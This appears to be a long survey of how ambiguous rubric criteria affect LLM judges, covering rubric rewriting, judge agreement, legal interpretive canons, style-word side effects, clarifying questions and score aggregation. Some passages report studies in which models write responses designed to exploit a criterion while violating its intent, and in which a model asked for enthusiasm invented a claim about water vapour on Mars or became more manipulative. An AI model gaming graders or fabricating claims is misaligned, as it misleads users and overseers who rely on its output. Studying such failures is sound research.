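On SummEval, the rewrite increased agreement among the judges, with an interval of 0.046 to 0.092 for the increase. Random rewrites barely changed agreement, so it mattered which clauses the editor changed. But the rewrite didn't bring the judges measurably closer to the experts. The study measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items and is 1 when the orders are identical. Tau changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or a small loss is still possible.

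Neither of the other datasets met the criteria for an effect. On HealthBench, the 0.023 drop in agreement with physicians was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The procedure also had little chance to work there because it changed only five of the 34 criteria and added examples to none of them. Those five covered 15% of the scored items.

The comparison with the control is more worrying for anyone hoping to do without human ratings. On all three datasets, the judges were slightly closer to people after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and every interval included zero, though only barely on SummEval. These results are weak evidence that the targeted edits did harm, and they give no sign that the edits helped.

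The comparison with the original rubric also combines two changes, rewriting the rubric and splitting it into a list of clauses. On SummEval, splitting alone lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, though this drop could be chance. Tau was 0.494 after the targeted rewrites and 0.516 after the random ones. Rewriting may therefore have helped a little, and splitting may have cancelled the gain. Even so, the rewrites that raised consensus were not the ones that agreed best with the experts.

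### Why consensus can grow without validity

An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts can tell that a clause has two readings, but not which one the human raters used. Rewriting the clause to specify either reading will make the judges agree more.

Suppose readers take "easy to remember" to mean that a takeaway has a mnemonic. Two of five judges read it the same way, but the other three take it to mean that the takeaway uses simple language. The editor notices the disagreement and rewrites the criterion to require simple language.

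| Takeaway | Readers | Judges who pass it before | Judges who pass it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use a budget to track your expenses" | Fail | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Mind the three Ds" | Pass | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The 50/30/20 rule | Pass | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Utilize a comprehensive financial management system" | Fail | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On average, 70% of the pairs of judges agree on a takeaway before the rewrite, and all of them agree afterwards. But the majority verdict is the same in every row, so it matches the readers on two of the four takeaways both times. The rewrite also removes the 3–2 splits, which were the only sign that the panel's verdicts on the first two takeaways were doubtful.

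In Han and Kim's study, the editor belonged to the same family as three of the judges, so it may have favored wording those three understood the same way. Han and Kim suggest that disagreement can show where a rubric is unclear, but that the evaluator should settle the meaning by consulting the annotators' instructions or a few human ratings. If a criterion has an author, the author can explain what it means.

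Some unclear criteria have only one correct rewrite. For example, one HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked for more information and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The evaluator can rewrite the criterion as the question "Does the response ask the user for more information?" and store "no" as the expected answer, as CoPrompter does. This rewrite doesn't exclude a valid reading, because no competent reader thought the criterion meant the opposite.

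### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Some rubric edits do increase agreement between judges and people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, different versions of rubrics for student essays and for instruction following. They compared the models' scores with existing human ratings, again using Kendall's tau.

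Scoring each criterion in a separate call was the most dependable edit. On instruction following, tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions about an output at once, they answered "yes" to nearly all of them. On essays, the gain was smaller and less consistent.

Adding background information and three scored examples, one each of high, medium and low quality, raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. For word choice in one assignment, its tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. On instruction following, examples made little difference to the separate yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they illustrated different questions from the one the judge had to answer. For instance, an example of a good blog post may not help a judge decide whether a takeaway is memorable.

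Explaining why an example passes may also matter. The original instructions for scoring whole essays contained 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on an assignment whose examples came with explanations, and raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on one whose examples had none. The assignments differed in other ways, but adding a sentence to explain why an example passes takes little effort.

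In all these comparisons, only the judges saw the edited rubrics. The people had given their ratings earlier, under the original instructions. The study is therefore a good test of whether an edit helps a judge reproduce human ratings, but it can't show whether the edits would help people agree with each other. This design also explains how the results can differ from Han and Kim's. The judge could learn from examples scored by human raters how those people applied the criterion, whereas Han and Kim's editor had only the judges' own verdicts.

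Rewritten criteria would probably help little where people are deeply divided. GPT-4o's tau on overall instruction-following scores was 0.792 for outputs where all three people agreed and 0.220 where all three differed. Huynh and colleagues say that a rubric can't fix inherently ambiguous data.

### Using human preferences to repair a rubric

Roy and colleagues start from pairs of responses with a label for the preferred one. A model proposes criteria that distinguish the two responses in each pair, and software merges these into a rubric of about 20. Three model judges then put each criterion through five design checks:

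- It measures a single behavior.
- Its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- A judge can assess it from the prompt, the response and any context supplied.
- The conditions for high and low scores are concrete enough to apply.
- It is clear when the criterion applies.

The original "easy to remember" criterion fails the fourth check. It arguably fails the third too, because the text doesn't show whether readers will remember a takeaway next week. The rewrite passes both because it concerns only the words on the page.

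To repair a rubric, Roy and colleagues keep a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it often enough. Brevity, for example, may distinguish the responses in many pairs but fail this test because people prefer the shorter one only half the time. The method removes criteria but doesn't reword them. On new pairs, it raised the share of preferences that judges predicted correctly from 65.0% to 68.6%.

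The gain averaged about 11 percentage points on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model, but only one to two points on each of the other three datasets. When judges gave a direct verdict, their average accuracy was 68.2% with no rubric, 65.6% with the original rubric and 68.3% with the repaired one, so the repair mostly undid the harm from the original criteria.

It also lowered alpha among judges from 0.531 to 0.499 and the average number of design checks passed from 4.21 to 3.83. The rubric that better predicted preferences thus did slightly worse on agreement and design checks, which is another reason not to select rubrics by agreement alone.

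Roy and colleagues reword criteria for another purpose, to make them harder to exploit. One model writes responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model scores them, and a third, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether the high-scoring ones are genuine. The attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time with the original criteria and 36.0% with criteria rewritten using the seven repairs. Alpha hardly changed, and accuracy on preferences didn't improve, at 64.9%.

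Rubrics with high agreement were still vulnerable to such responses. Among rubrics from other methods, the one with the second-highest alpha (0.558) was the easiest to exploit, and the one with the lowest (0.319) was the hardest. Specific wording can make exploitation easier because it gives a model exact features to imitate. If the finance author had chosen the mnemonic reading and required "a rhyme or an acronym", "Save and behave" would pass, although it gives almost no advice. A clause that gives no credit for a rhyme without usable advice would close that loophole.

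### Rules of interpretation borrowed from law

Courts face a similar problem with statutes, which they can't always send back for redrafting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two legal remedies. The first is to keep the rule and give judges instructions for interpreting it, as courts do with established canons of construction. The second is to rewrite the rule, as an agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a vague statute.

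They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic used to train Claude, and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. To measure inconsistency, they used the entropy of the verdicts,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. With logarithms to base 2 and yes-or-no verdicts, five unanimous judges have an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97.

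For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about wanting only what benefits humanity, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

The researchers then tested the five rules with the highest entropy on 5,000 conversations. They added one of 12 interpretive strategies to the judges' prompts. The narrow strategy resembles textualism, which interprets a rule by its wording, and the broad strategy resembles purposivism, which interprets it by its purpose. The other ten came from more specific canons. For all five rules, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the prompt gave no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

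A shared strategy for interpreting criteria could be useful when an evaluator has hundreds of them and can't define every term. For "easy to remember", a broad strategy would have judges ask whether the wording helps readers recall the advice, so both a plain slogan and a mnemonic could pass. A narrower strategy might have them look for a specific feature, but they would still need to know which one. Without instructions, the models tended towards broad readings, though less so for some rules than for others.

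He and colleagues argue that allowing fewer strategies can only lower entropy or leave it unchanged. This is true when a single strategy remains and every judge follows it consistently, but not in general. If 10 of 12 strategies lead to "yes" and two to "no", entropy is 0.65. Keeping only one strategy for each answer raises it to 1. An evaluator who wants consistency should therefore choose one strategy and check that the judges follow it.

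For the second remedy, one model applies all 12 strategies to a rule, which simulates 12 reasonable interpreters. A second model rewrites the rule to reduce their disagreement. In the general form of the method, the aim is to find the set of rules *C* that minimizes

max *D*(*s*) + λΩ(*C*),

where *D*(*s*) is the disagreement over scenario *s*, the maximum is over all scenarios, and Ω is a penalty for undesirable rules, such as very long ones or ones far from the original text. The weight λ controls how much the penalty counts. He and colleagues report that both remedies significantly improved consistency.

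The formula ignores what the rule's authors meant, so a rewrite with the wrong reading scores as well as one with the right reading if interpreters agree on it equally. The penalty for changing the text offers some protection, but changing a single word can reverse a rule. The result is therefore open to the same doubt as the rise in alpha on SummEval, and in both cases someone who can speak for the rule's authors should approve the new wording.

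### When to leave a criterion open

He et al. don't want to remove all ambiguity. In law, vague wording can help a bill pass, though Dong et al. found no such benefit in public discussions. Vague wording also lets a rule cover situations its drafters didn't foresee.

That flexibility is also useful for writing tasks. If a criterion defines "engaging" as "opens with a question", a post that opens with a good story will fail. A model trained against that criterion may learn to open every post with a question.

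Criteria can be more ambiguous when someone can correct a bad reading. A blogger who reads every post before publishing may not need a definition at all, because she can reject a post that follows her instruction literally but misses what she meant. When an automated judge scores ten thousand outputs overnight, nobody is there to overrule it, so its criteria need more detail, or its disputed verdicts need to go to a person.

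Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure how readers differ. If a publisher wants to know whether older and younger readers find the same posts engaging, the raters should see the word "engaging" without a definition. With a definition, both groups would judge whether the posts meet it, and the publisher would learn much less about what each group enjoys.

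## Finding out which reading a model follows

If a model writes a finance post whose takeaways contain no mnemonic, it may be unable to write one, or it may have taken "easy to remember" to mean simple language. The evaluator can't tell which from a single post, but can find out by changing the prompt.

### Comparing the bare instruction with explicit ones

She samples several posts from the instruction as written, each in a new conversation, and scores every post on every reading she has listed. A post passes a reading only if all three takeaways do. Then, for each reading, she replaces the ambiguous phrase with that reading, such as "each takeaway must contain a mnemonic device", samples the same number of posts and scores them on all the readings again.

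Suppose 9 of the 10 posts from the bare instruction use simple language and 4 use mnemonics. When she explicitly asks for mnemonics, 9 of 10 posts have them. The model can evidently write mnemonics, so the 4 out of 10 reflects its default reading of the instruction, not inability. If she had scored only the first ten posts, and only on the mnemonic reading, she would have reported a 60% failure rate without learning that the model usually writes mnemonics when asked.

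Other results call for other explanations:

| Passes with the bare instruction | Passes when the reading is explicit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Most | The model can follow this reading but usually doesn't by default. |
| Few | Few | The model can't do it reliably, or the scoring misses its successes. |
| Most | Most | This is the model's default reading, or it writes this way regardless. |
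| Most | Few | The explicit wording probably conflicts with another part of the prompt. |

The evaluator can distinguish between the two explanations in the third row by deleting "easy to remember" and sampling ten more posts. If nine of them still use simple language, the phrase had no visible effect on that quality.

She should also keep the scores for each post, because the totals don't show how many posts pass both readings. If 9 of 10 posts pass one reading and 4 of 10 pass the other, at least 3 pass both. The model may sometimes be making a post memorable in both ways.

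Rates estimated from 10 posts are very uncertain. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and 17% to 69% for 4 out of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057 for the difference, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The conclusion about ability is safer because it depends only on the 9 out of 10, and even the low end of that interval is above half. To show that the explicit wording raised the rate, she needs more posts. If the rates stayed the same with 30 posts for each wording, at 12 of 30 and 27 of 30, the intervals would narrow to 25% to 58% and 74% to 97%. These intervals apply only to the prompts she sampled from, so she should use several blog topics.

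Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, made a similar comparison for requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20. Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

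These defaults changed between model versions. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce skimmable text without being asked. Both versions are old, but the change is a good reason to repeat the test after every model update. Evaluators should also state only one reading at a time, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as prompts included more of them.

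### What a subjective word does to the rest of the text

A subjective word can also have effects that nobody would list as readings. Jones and colleagues developed TED (thesaurus error detector) to find them. It compares two records of which phrases go together, one taken from the model and one from people.

To record how a model interprets a phrase such as "enthusiastic", one study had the model write or edit text with the phrase in the prompt. The study then calculated how the model's internal representation of the prompt without the phrase would have to change to make the enthusiastic text more likely. Averaging this change over 100 prompts gave a list of numbers (a vector) for each phrase. Phrases whose vectors point in nearly the same direction should change the output in similar ways.

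To record human expectations, three annotators said whether they would expect an edit for one quality to produce the other. Labelling all 27,084 pairs of phrases would have cost too much, so they labelled the 1,260 that the model treated as very similar or very different. An answer counted only if all three annotators agreed on it.

A pair of qualities that was similar for the model but unexpected for people was a possible *unexpected side effect*. The reverse was a possible *inadequate update*, where requesting one quality fails to produce another that people expect. To test each pair, Jones and colleagues generated text for 100 prompts with and without the requested quality, and GPT-4 judged which version had more of the other quality.

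The researchers tested Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on editing answers to ethical questions and on writing pieces such as blog posts and memos. The table shows how often the predicted side effect appeared. People also found the comparison pairs unexpected, but the researchers chose those pairs without using the model's vectors.

| Task | Model | Pairs found by TED | Comparison pairs |
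|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Editing | Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Writing | Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| Writing | Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% |

Inadequate updates were less common. The predicted ones appeared in 28% to 62% of comparisons, and the highest figure comes from only two pairs.

An article about the James Webb Space Telescope best illustrates the link between "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" in Llama 3. When asked for an enthusiastic version, the model wrote that the telescope had detected water vapor on Mars, which "could be a sign of past or present life", and called this a major breakthrough in the search for extraterrestrial life. The plain version described the telescope's images of nebulae. Llama 3's humorous pieces were also more inaccurate than its plain ones in all 100 comparisons. When Mistral edited text to support the "value of freedom",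 a phrase from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, the result was more manipulative 85% of the time.

Other examples are weaker. A quirky article about data privacy had a title warning readers that their toaster was watching them, and GPT-4 judged it more harmful than the plain article. Because the judge only compared pairs of texts, a rate of 95% for "more harmful" doesn't mean that 95% of the texts were harmful. The writing prompts also asked for text that was "maximally" quirky or enthusiastic, which most users wouldn't ask for.

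The human expectations are doubtful too, because annotators were instructed to label a change "unexpected" if it made the text worse, for example by making it insulting. Many people would probably expect a witty article to be less respectful than a plain one, but this rule discouraged annotators from saying so. The judge, GPT-4, seems to be a smaller problem. On 200 comparisons, it matched the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time, compared with 91% for individual annotators.

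The closest study of newer models is *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, by Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 common style words on eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared each styled reply with a neutral one of similar length. If a style word had no effect on another quality, the styled reply would win half the comparisons on that quality. For 55.8% of the pairs of style word and quality, the win rate was at least ten percentage points above or below 50%, after correction for the number of tests. When Gemma 4 31B was told to be friendly in everyday conversation, its replies seemed more professional than the neutral ones only 16% of the time.

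The study by Cho and colleagues shows that newer models still change several qualities in response to one style word. It isn't a replication, because it didn't ask people what they expected and didn't test "enthusiastic" or "witty". Asking for the lost quality as well, as in "friendly but professional", moved that quality 28.5 points in the desired direction on average but weakened the originally requested style by 13.5 points. An explicit request for mnemonics could similarly make the language less simple, so the evaluator should score those posts on both readings.

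### Choosing a reading without saying so

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion by which people would normally decide. People and institutions also do this, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model does it for far more users and in confident prose that readers may take as final.

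One of their examples is an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The word can mean changing how land looks or maintaining its plants, among other things, and the answer depends on which meaning applies. When Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, it said yes and gave a tidy explanation that left out the competing meanings.

They explain why unannounced choices could be harmful, but don't measure how often models make them or how much harm results. The measurements they cite, such as a finding that models offer only a few generic descriptions of "democracy", come from other researchers. They present their broadest prediction, that people who rely on models may become less able to tolerate ambiguity, as plausible but not established.

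*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements for factual questions. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but they sought clarification at most about 5% of the time when asked to answer the same questions.

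The title may overstate what the models know. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that does that will correctly label many ambiguous ones without understanding them. The study also doesn't distinguish answers that state the chosen reading from answers that don't. "In the 1982 film, it was Aileen Quinn" would count as a direct answer, although the user can see from it which version the model chose.

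The models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. But *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also tended to answer immediately when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity.

### When to ask, offer versions or state the reading

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) prompts a model to ask a clarifying question only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. "Pay the bills before the thrills" is both simple and a mnemonic, so a model that can write three takeaways like it doesn't need to ask which reading the user meant. A model also has no reason to offer mnemonics if it can't write them, and the test with explicit instructions shows whether it can.

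When the readings need different outputs, whether to ask or guess depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose 70% of users mean simple language, answering a question takes a user one minute, and fixing the wrong kind of post takes five. Guessing simple language then loses the user an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, so it is better to ask. If 90% mean simple language, the average loss is only half a minute, so it is better to guess. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes an assistant trained to use numerical penalties in its input to decide whether to ask a question, give one answer or give several.

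Offering several versions works well when the output is short and there are few readings. A blogger can compare two sets of three takeaways in seconds, but she may not want to read two full posts. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better when a request has more than five readings. If nobody is available to answer, as in an automated overnight run, the model can choose the most likely reading and state it in a sentence.

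### Scoring questions, versions and stated readings

If the model asks a clarifying question instead of writing a post, the evaluator has nothing to score until someone answers. Dutta and colleagues use a simulated user to answer, with a short list of preferences that together determine what the user wants. The simulated user reveals a preference only when the model asks about it or gets it wrong, and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgment.

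They then count three kinds of fault. If a user's only preference is for mnemonics, a model that writes plain takeaways without asking makes an *incorrect assumption*. Asking which kind of takeaway she wants is not a fault, but asking again is a *repeated clarification*. Asking whether she wants emojis is an *irrelevant clarification*.

Irrelevant questions count for less early in the conversation, when the model has more reason to explore. Each one adds

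1 / *I*^(1 − *r*/*n*)

to the count, where *I* is the number of sensible interpretations, *n* is the number of preferences and *r* is how many of them the model already has right or the user has revealed. With two interpretations and one preference, the emoji question counts as half a fault before the user mentions mnemonics and as a full fault afterwards.

A conversation with no faults is *clean*. The table shows GPT-5.4's share of clean conversations on three benchmarks under different instructions.

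| Benchmark | No instruction about ambiguity | Told to ask when a request is ambiguous | Prompt refined using the three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| Database questions | 36.0% | 17.4% | 44.8% |
| Charts | 19.9% | 29.6% | 32.0% |

On factual questions, incorrect assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation when the model was told to ask, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The refined prompt did best on all three benchmarks, though Dutta and colleagues developed it from conversations on the same benchmarks.

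The low scores without instructions come partly from the test's design. The 1,142 factual questions became 3,649 test cases, one for each interpretation. A model that always answers immediately with a single reading can be right on only one case per question, or about 31% of them, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. Rare interpretations count as much as common ones, so the score doesn't show how often the model would guess correctly for real users. An evaluator who knows how many users mean each reading can weight the cases accordingly.

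When a response contains several versions, an evaluator can score it as Saparina and Lapata do in training, by recall if the request is ambiguous and by precision if it isn't. The evaluator should also check that each version satisfies the reading it is labeled with. Dutta and colleagues would treat each version as a separate assumption. That makes sense for full posts, which take time to read, but seems too strict for short takeaways.

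When a model states which reading it followed, the evaluation needs one score for whether the output satisfies that reading and another for whether the user meant it. Suppose a user asks for memorable takeaways and the model says it used simple language. If the takeaways are full of investment jargon, the model has failed on its own reading. If they are plain but the user wanted mnemonics, the model has followed a fair reading but missed her intention, and she can see from its statement what to change. A statement such as "I made the takeaways memorable" deserves no credit because she can't tell from it which reading the model chose.

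## Combining the results into a score or a verdict

Of the ten finance posts the model wrote from the bare instruction, nine use simple language and four contain mnemonics. If three do both, then six use only simple language, one has only mnemonics, and none fails both readings. The score for "easy to remember" can then range from 30%, if the evaluator requires both readings, to 100%, if either is enough.

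### One criterion with several readings

The table compares these posts with ten from a second model. Six of the second model's posts use simple language, six contain mnemonics and five do both.

| Rule | Question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reading is enough | How often did the model do something the instruction could fairly mean? | 100% | 70% |
| Simple language only | How often did it do what the author wanted, if she meant simple language? | 90% | 60% |
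| Mnemonic only | How often did it do what she wanted, if she meant mnemonics? | 40% | 60% |
| All readings required | How often would a post suit every user, whatever they meant? | 30% | 50% |
| Weighted by users, 70/30 | How often would a random user get what she meant? | 75% | 60% |

The last row assumes that 70% of users mean simple language and 30% mean mnemonics, so the first model scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. Because the first model wins under three of the rules and the second wins under the other two, an evaluator should choose her rule before she sees the scores.

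If the author has chosen a reading, the evaluator should use it. Otherwise, accepting any fair reading is fairest to the model, as in Guerdan and colleagues' measure of "true performance". Requiring a response to satisfy every reading makes sense when one text has to serve people who mean different things, such as a company template that many clients will use unchanged. Both scores depend on how many readings are listed, because each added reading can only raise the "any" score and lower the "all" score. One unfair reading can therefore distort both.

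The verdict can also depend on whether the evaluator scores whole posts or individual takeaways. A post passes a reading only if all three of its takeaways do. A post with two plain takeaways and one mnemonic in difficult words therefore fails both readings, although each takeaway is memorable in some sense. An evaluator who applied the "any" rule to takeaways instead of posts would pass it, so she should say which unit she used.

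The weighted score requires an estimate of what users mean, but the estimate doesn't have to be precise. If a share *s* of users mean simple language, the first model's score is 40 + 50*s*, so an error of ten percentage points in *s* changes the score by five points.

Averaging the readings equally without such an estimate assumes that users are evenly split among them. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026), a study of ambiguous database questions, reports both recall, the share of interpretations a model finds, and AllFound, the share of questions for which it finds every interpretation. If we treat each post as one question with two interpretations, the first model finds 13 of 20, for a recall of 65%, and its AllFound score is 30%. Reporting 65% as the share of satisfied users would assume that half of users want each interpretation. The study also reports results for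 only those questions where the model can answer each specific version. The test with explicit instructions makes the same restriction possible for writing criteria.

A weighted average can also hide the fact that a model never satisfies some users. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) shows this for search engines. If 51% of people who search for an ambiguous term want one meaning and 49% want the other, a common weighted metric gives a higher score to two results for the first meaning than to one result for each. Almost half of the users then get no result for the meaning they want. In our example, a model that always writes plain takeaways and never a mnemonic scores 70%. A model that satisfies both readings in six posts and neither in the other four scores 60%, though it serves both groups equally well.

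Takehi and colleagues propose measuring the average loss among the worst-served fraction of users. For the first model, the worst-served half is the 30% who want mnemonics and another 20% who want simple language. Their average pass rate is (0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 90) / 0.5 = 60%, compared with 75% for all users. Scoring only the worst-served reading would be simpler, but then a reading held by one user in a million could determine the score.

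The evaluator should report a range unless the instruction's author has settled on one reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) does this for political texts that have no single right label. It counts every ambiguous text as 0 for the lower bound and as 1 for the upper bound. By the same method, the first model's score ranges from 30% to 100%, because seven of its posts pass one reading and fail the other.

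Nakamura and colleagues identify ambiguous texts by looking for disagreement among language models, a method that would miss a reading no model adopts. An evaluator who has scored every post against a written list of readings can count the ambiguous posts directly, though her list may also omit a reading. She can learn little about the model's quality from bounds this wide, but she can see that the score depends mostly on a decision nobody has made. She should publish the score for each reading and the number of posts that meet both, so that anyone can calculate the result under any of the five rules.

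### Several criteria

Most instructions have more than one criterion. CoPrompter first calculates the share of outputs that meet each one:

criterion score = outputs that meet the criterion / all outputs × 100%

Its overall score counts only the criteria that every output meets:

overall score = criteria that every output meets / all criteria × 100%

Suppose all ten posts have three takeaways and nine give actionable advice. The tenth is one of the six that are plain but have no mnemonic. The table shows how the rule for "easy to remember" affects the results of three ways of combining the criteria.

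| Rule for readings | "Easy to remember" | CoPrompter's overall score | Simple average | Posts that meet all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reading | 100% | 67% | 97% | 90% |
| Simple language | 90% | 33% | 93% | 80% |
| Weighted 70/30 | 75% | 33% | 88% | 68% |
| Mnemonic | 40% | 33% | 77% | 40% |
| All readings | 30% | 33% | 73% | 30% |

CoPrompter's overall score is the same whether 30% or 90% of the posts are easy to remember, because one failure has the same effect as seven. The score helps someone who wants to know which instructions the model always follows, but it can't show gradual improvement. CoPrompter also scores categories of criteria the same way. If we classify the number of takeaways as objective and the other two criteria as subjective, the subjective score is 0% under every rule except "any", even though nine out of ten posts give actionable advice.

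The overall score also depends on the number of outputs. A model that meets a criterion 95% of the time has a 77% chance of meeting it in every one of five outputs, but only a 60% chance with ten. In Joshi and colleagues' user study, participants chose to generate between five and ten outputs, and one noticed that more outputs meant more chances for misalignment. Anyone who uses this score to compare two prompts should therefore generate the same number of outputs for each.

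The simple average avoids both problems, but it can overstate how well the model did. If the author wants mnemonics, it gives the model 77%, though only four of the ten posts do everything she asked. The last column is the most useful for someone who wants to publish posts without editing them. Its values can't be calculated from the criterion scores, so the evaluator has to keep the results for each post.

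### Weights and pass marks

One CoPrompter test user objected that an overall score of 9 out of 11 might not match their own judgment, because failing a minor instruction matters less than failing an important one, and suggested weighting the criteria. The formulas ignore CoPrompter's priority tags. Using the tags as weights might not help much, since another participant found them arbitrary and at odds with their own priorities.

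Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets:

score = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. With equal weights, minor criteria can outvote an essential one. In one of their examples, a response that gives the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation, so a less informative response wins.

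Splitting an instruction can cause the same problem. If an evaluator turns "a bulleted list of three takeaways in the conclusion" into three questions and adds one about advice and one about memorability, equal weights give format 60% of the score. She can prevent this by assigning a weight to each original instruction and dividing that weight among its questions.

Yang and colleagues ask a model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders, instead of asking it for numerical weights. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as twice as much. These ratios can conflict. For example, the model might judge that actionable advice matters more than memorability, and that both matter more than the number of takeaways. With a multiple of 2, comparing advice directly with the number of takeaways gives a ratio of 2, but going through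 memorability gives 2 × 2 = 4. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues take the weights from the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios. In this example, the weights are about 49% for advice, 31% for memorability and 20% for the number of takeaways.

Weights from this method predicted human preferences better than equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On Precise-IF, which tests precise instruction-following, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.2%. Weights that a model assigned directly beat equal weights by less than one point on four benchmarks and did slightly worse on the other two. Yang and colleagues chose some of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the gains a little. An evaluator who can reach the author should put these questions to her rather than to a model. She would need to make only three comparisons for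 three criteria, but 55 for eleven.

Elaborate weighting may bring little benefit over using a model's importance ratings as weights. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined the scores. Accuracy in predicting preferences changed by at most 1.67 percentage points. Their baseline already used importance ratings from a model, so the result doesn't show that equal weights would do as well.

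In the finance example, the rule for readings affects the score much more than the weights do. With weights of 49%, 31% and 20%, the first model scores 95% if any reading is enough and 73% if it must satisfy both. With equal weights, it scores 97% and 73%. An evaluator with limited time should spend it finding out what "easy to remember" means.

A weighted average also lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another. A post with three simple slogans and no usable advice meets two of the three criteria, so it would pass with equal weights and a pass mark of 60%. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting a minimum score for each component of a result. It gives AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a flat to rent. A judge scores each component from 1 to 5, using weights that people set in advance to combine the scores. A result passes if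 its weighted score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3.

A pass mark can also change the ranking. Suppose one system scores 90% on half of its tasks and 40% on the rest, while another scores 80% on all of them. The second has the higher average, 80% to 65%, but with a pass mark of 85%, only the first passes any tasks. The average counts partial success, which helps a developer see progress. The pass rate is closer to a user's experience if a nearly finished task is useless to her. For the finance posts, the author could require actionable advice and let high scores on some of the other criteria offset low scores on others.

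### When two outputs win on different criteria

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which of two outputs is better. If each is better on some criteria, the answer may depend on weights nobody has specified. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Response A offers walking and the bus and mentions that walking is free, while Response B briefly recommends one option.

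| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 35% | 15% |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 35% | 15% |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 15% | 35% |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 15% | 35% |

A wins by 70% to 30% with the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin with the second. The rubric lists the criteria without ranking them, so both weightings are *admissible*, meaning consistent with everything the rubric specifies.

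Pan and colleagues propose naming a winner only if every admissible weighting favors the same output. For each criterion, let *x*ₖ be 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does and 0 if they are equal. A's lead is Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight. A wins if its smallest lead under the admissible weights is above zero, and B wins if A's largest lead is below zero. For the campus question, A's lead ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so there is no winner.

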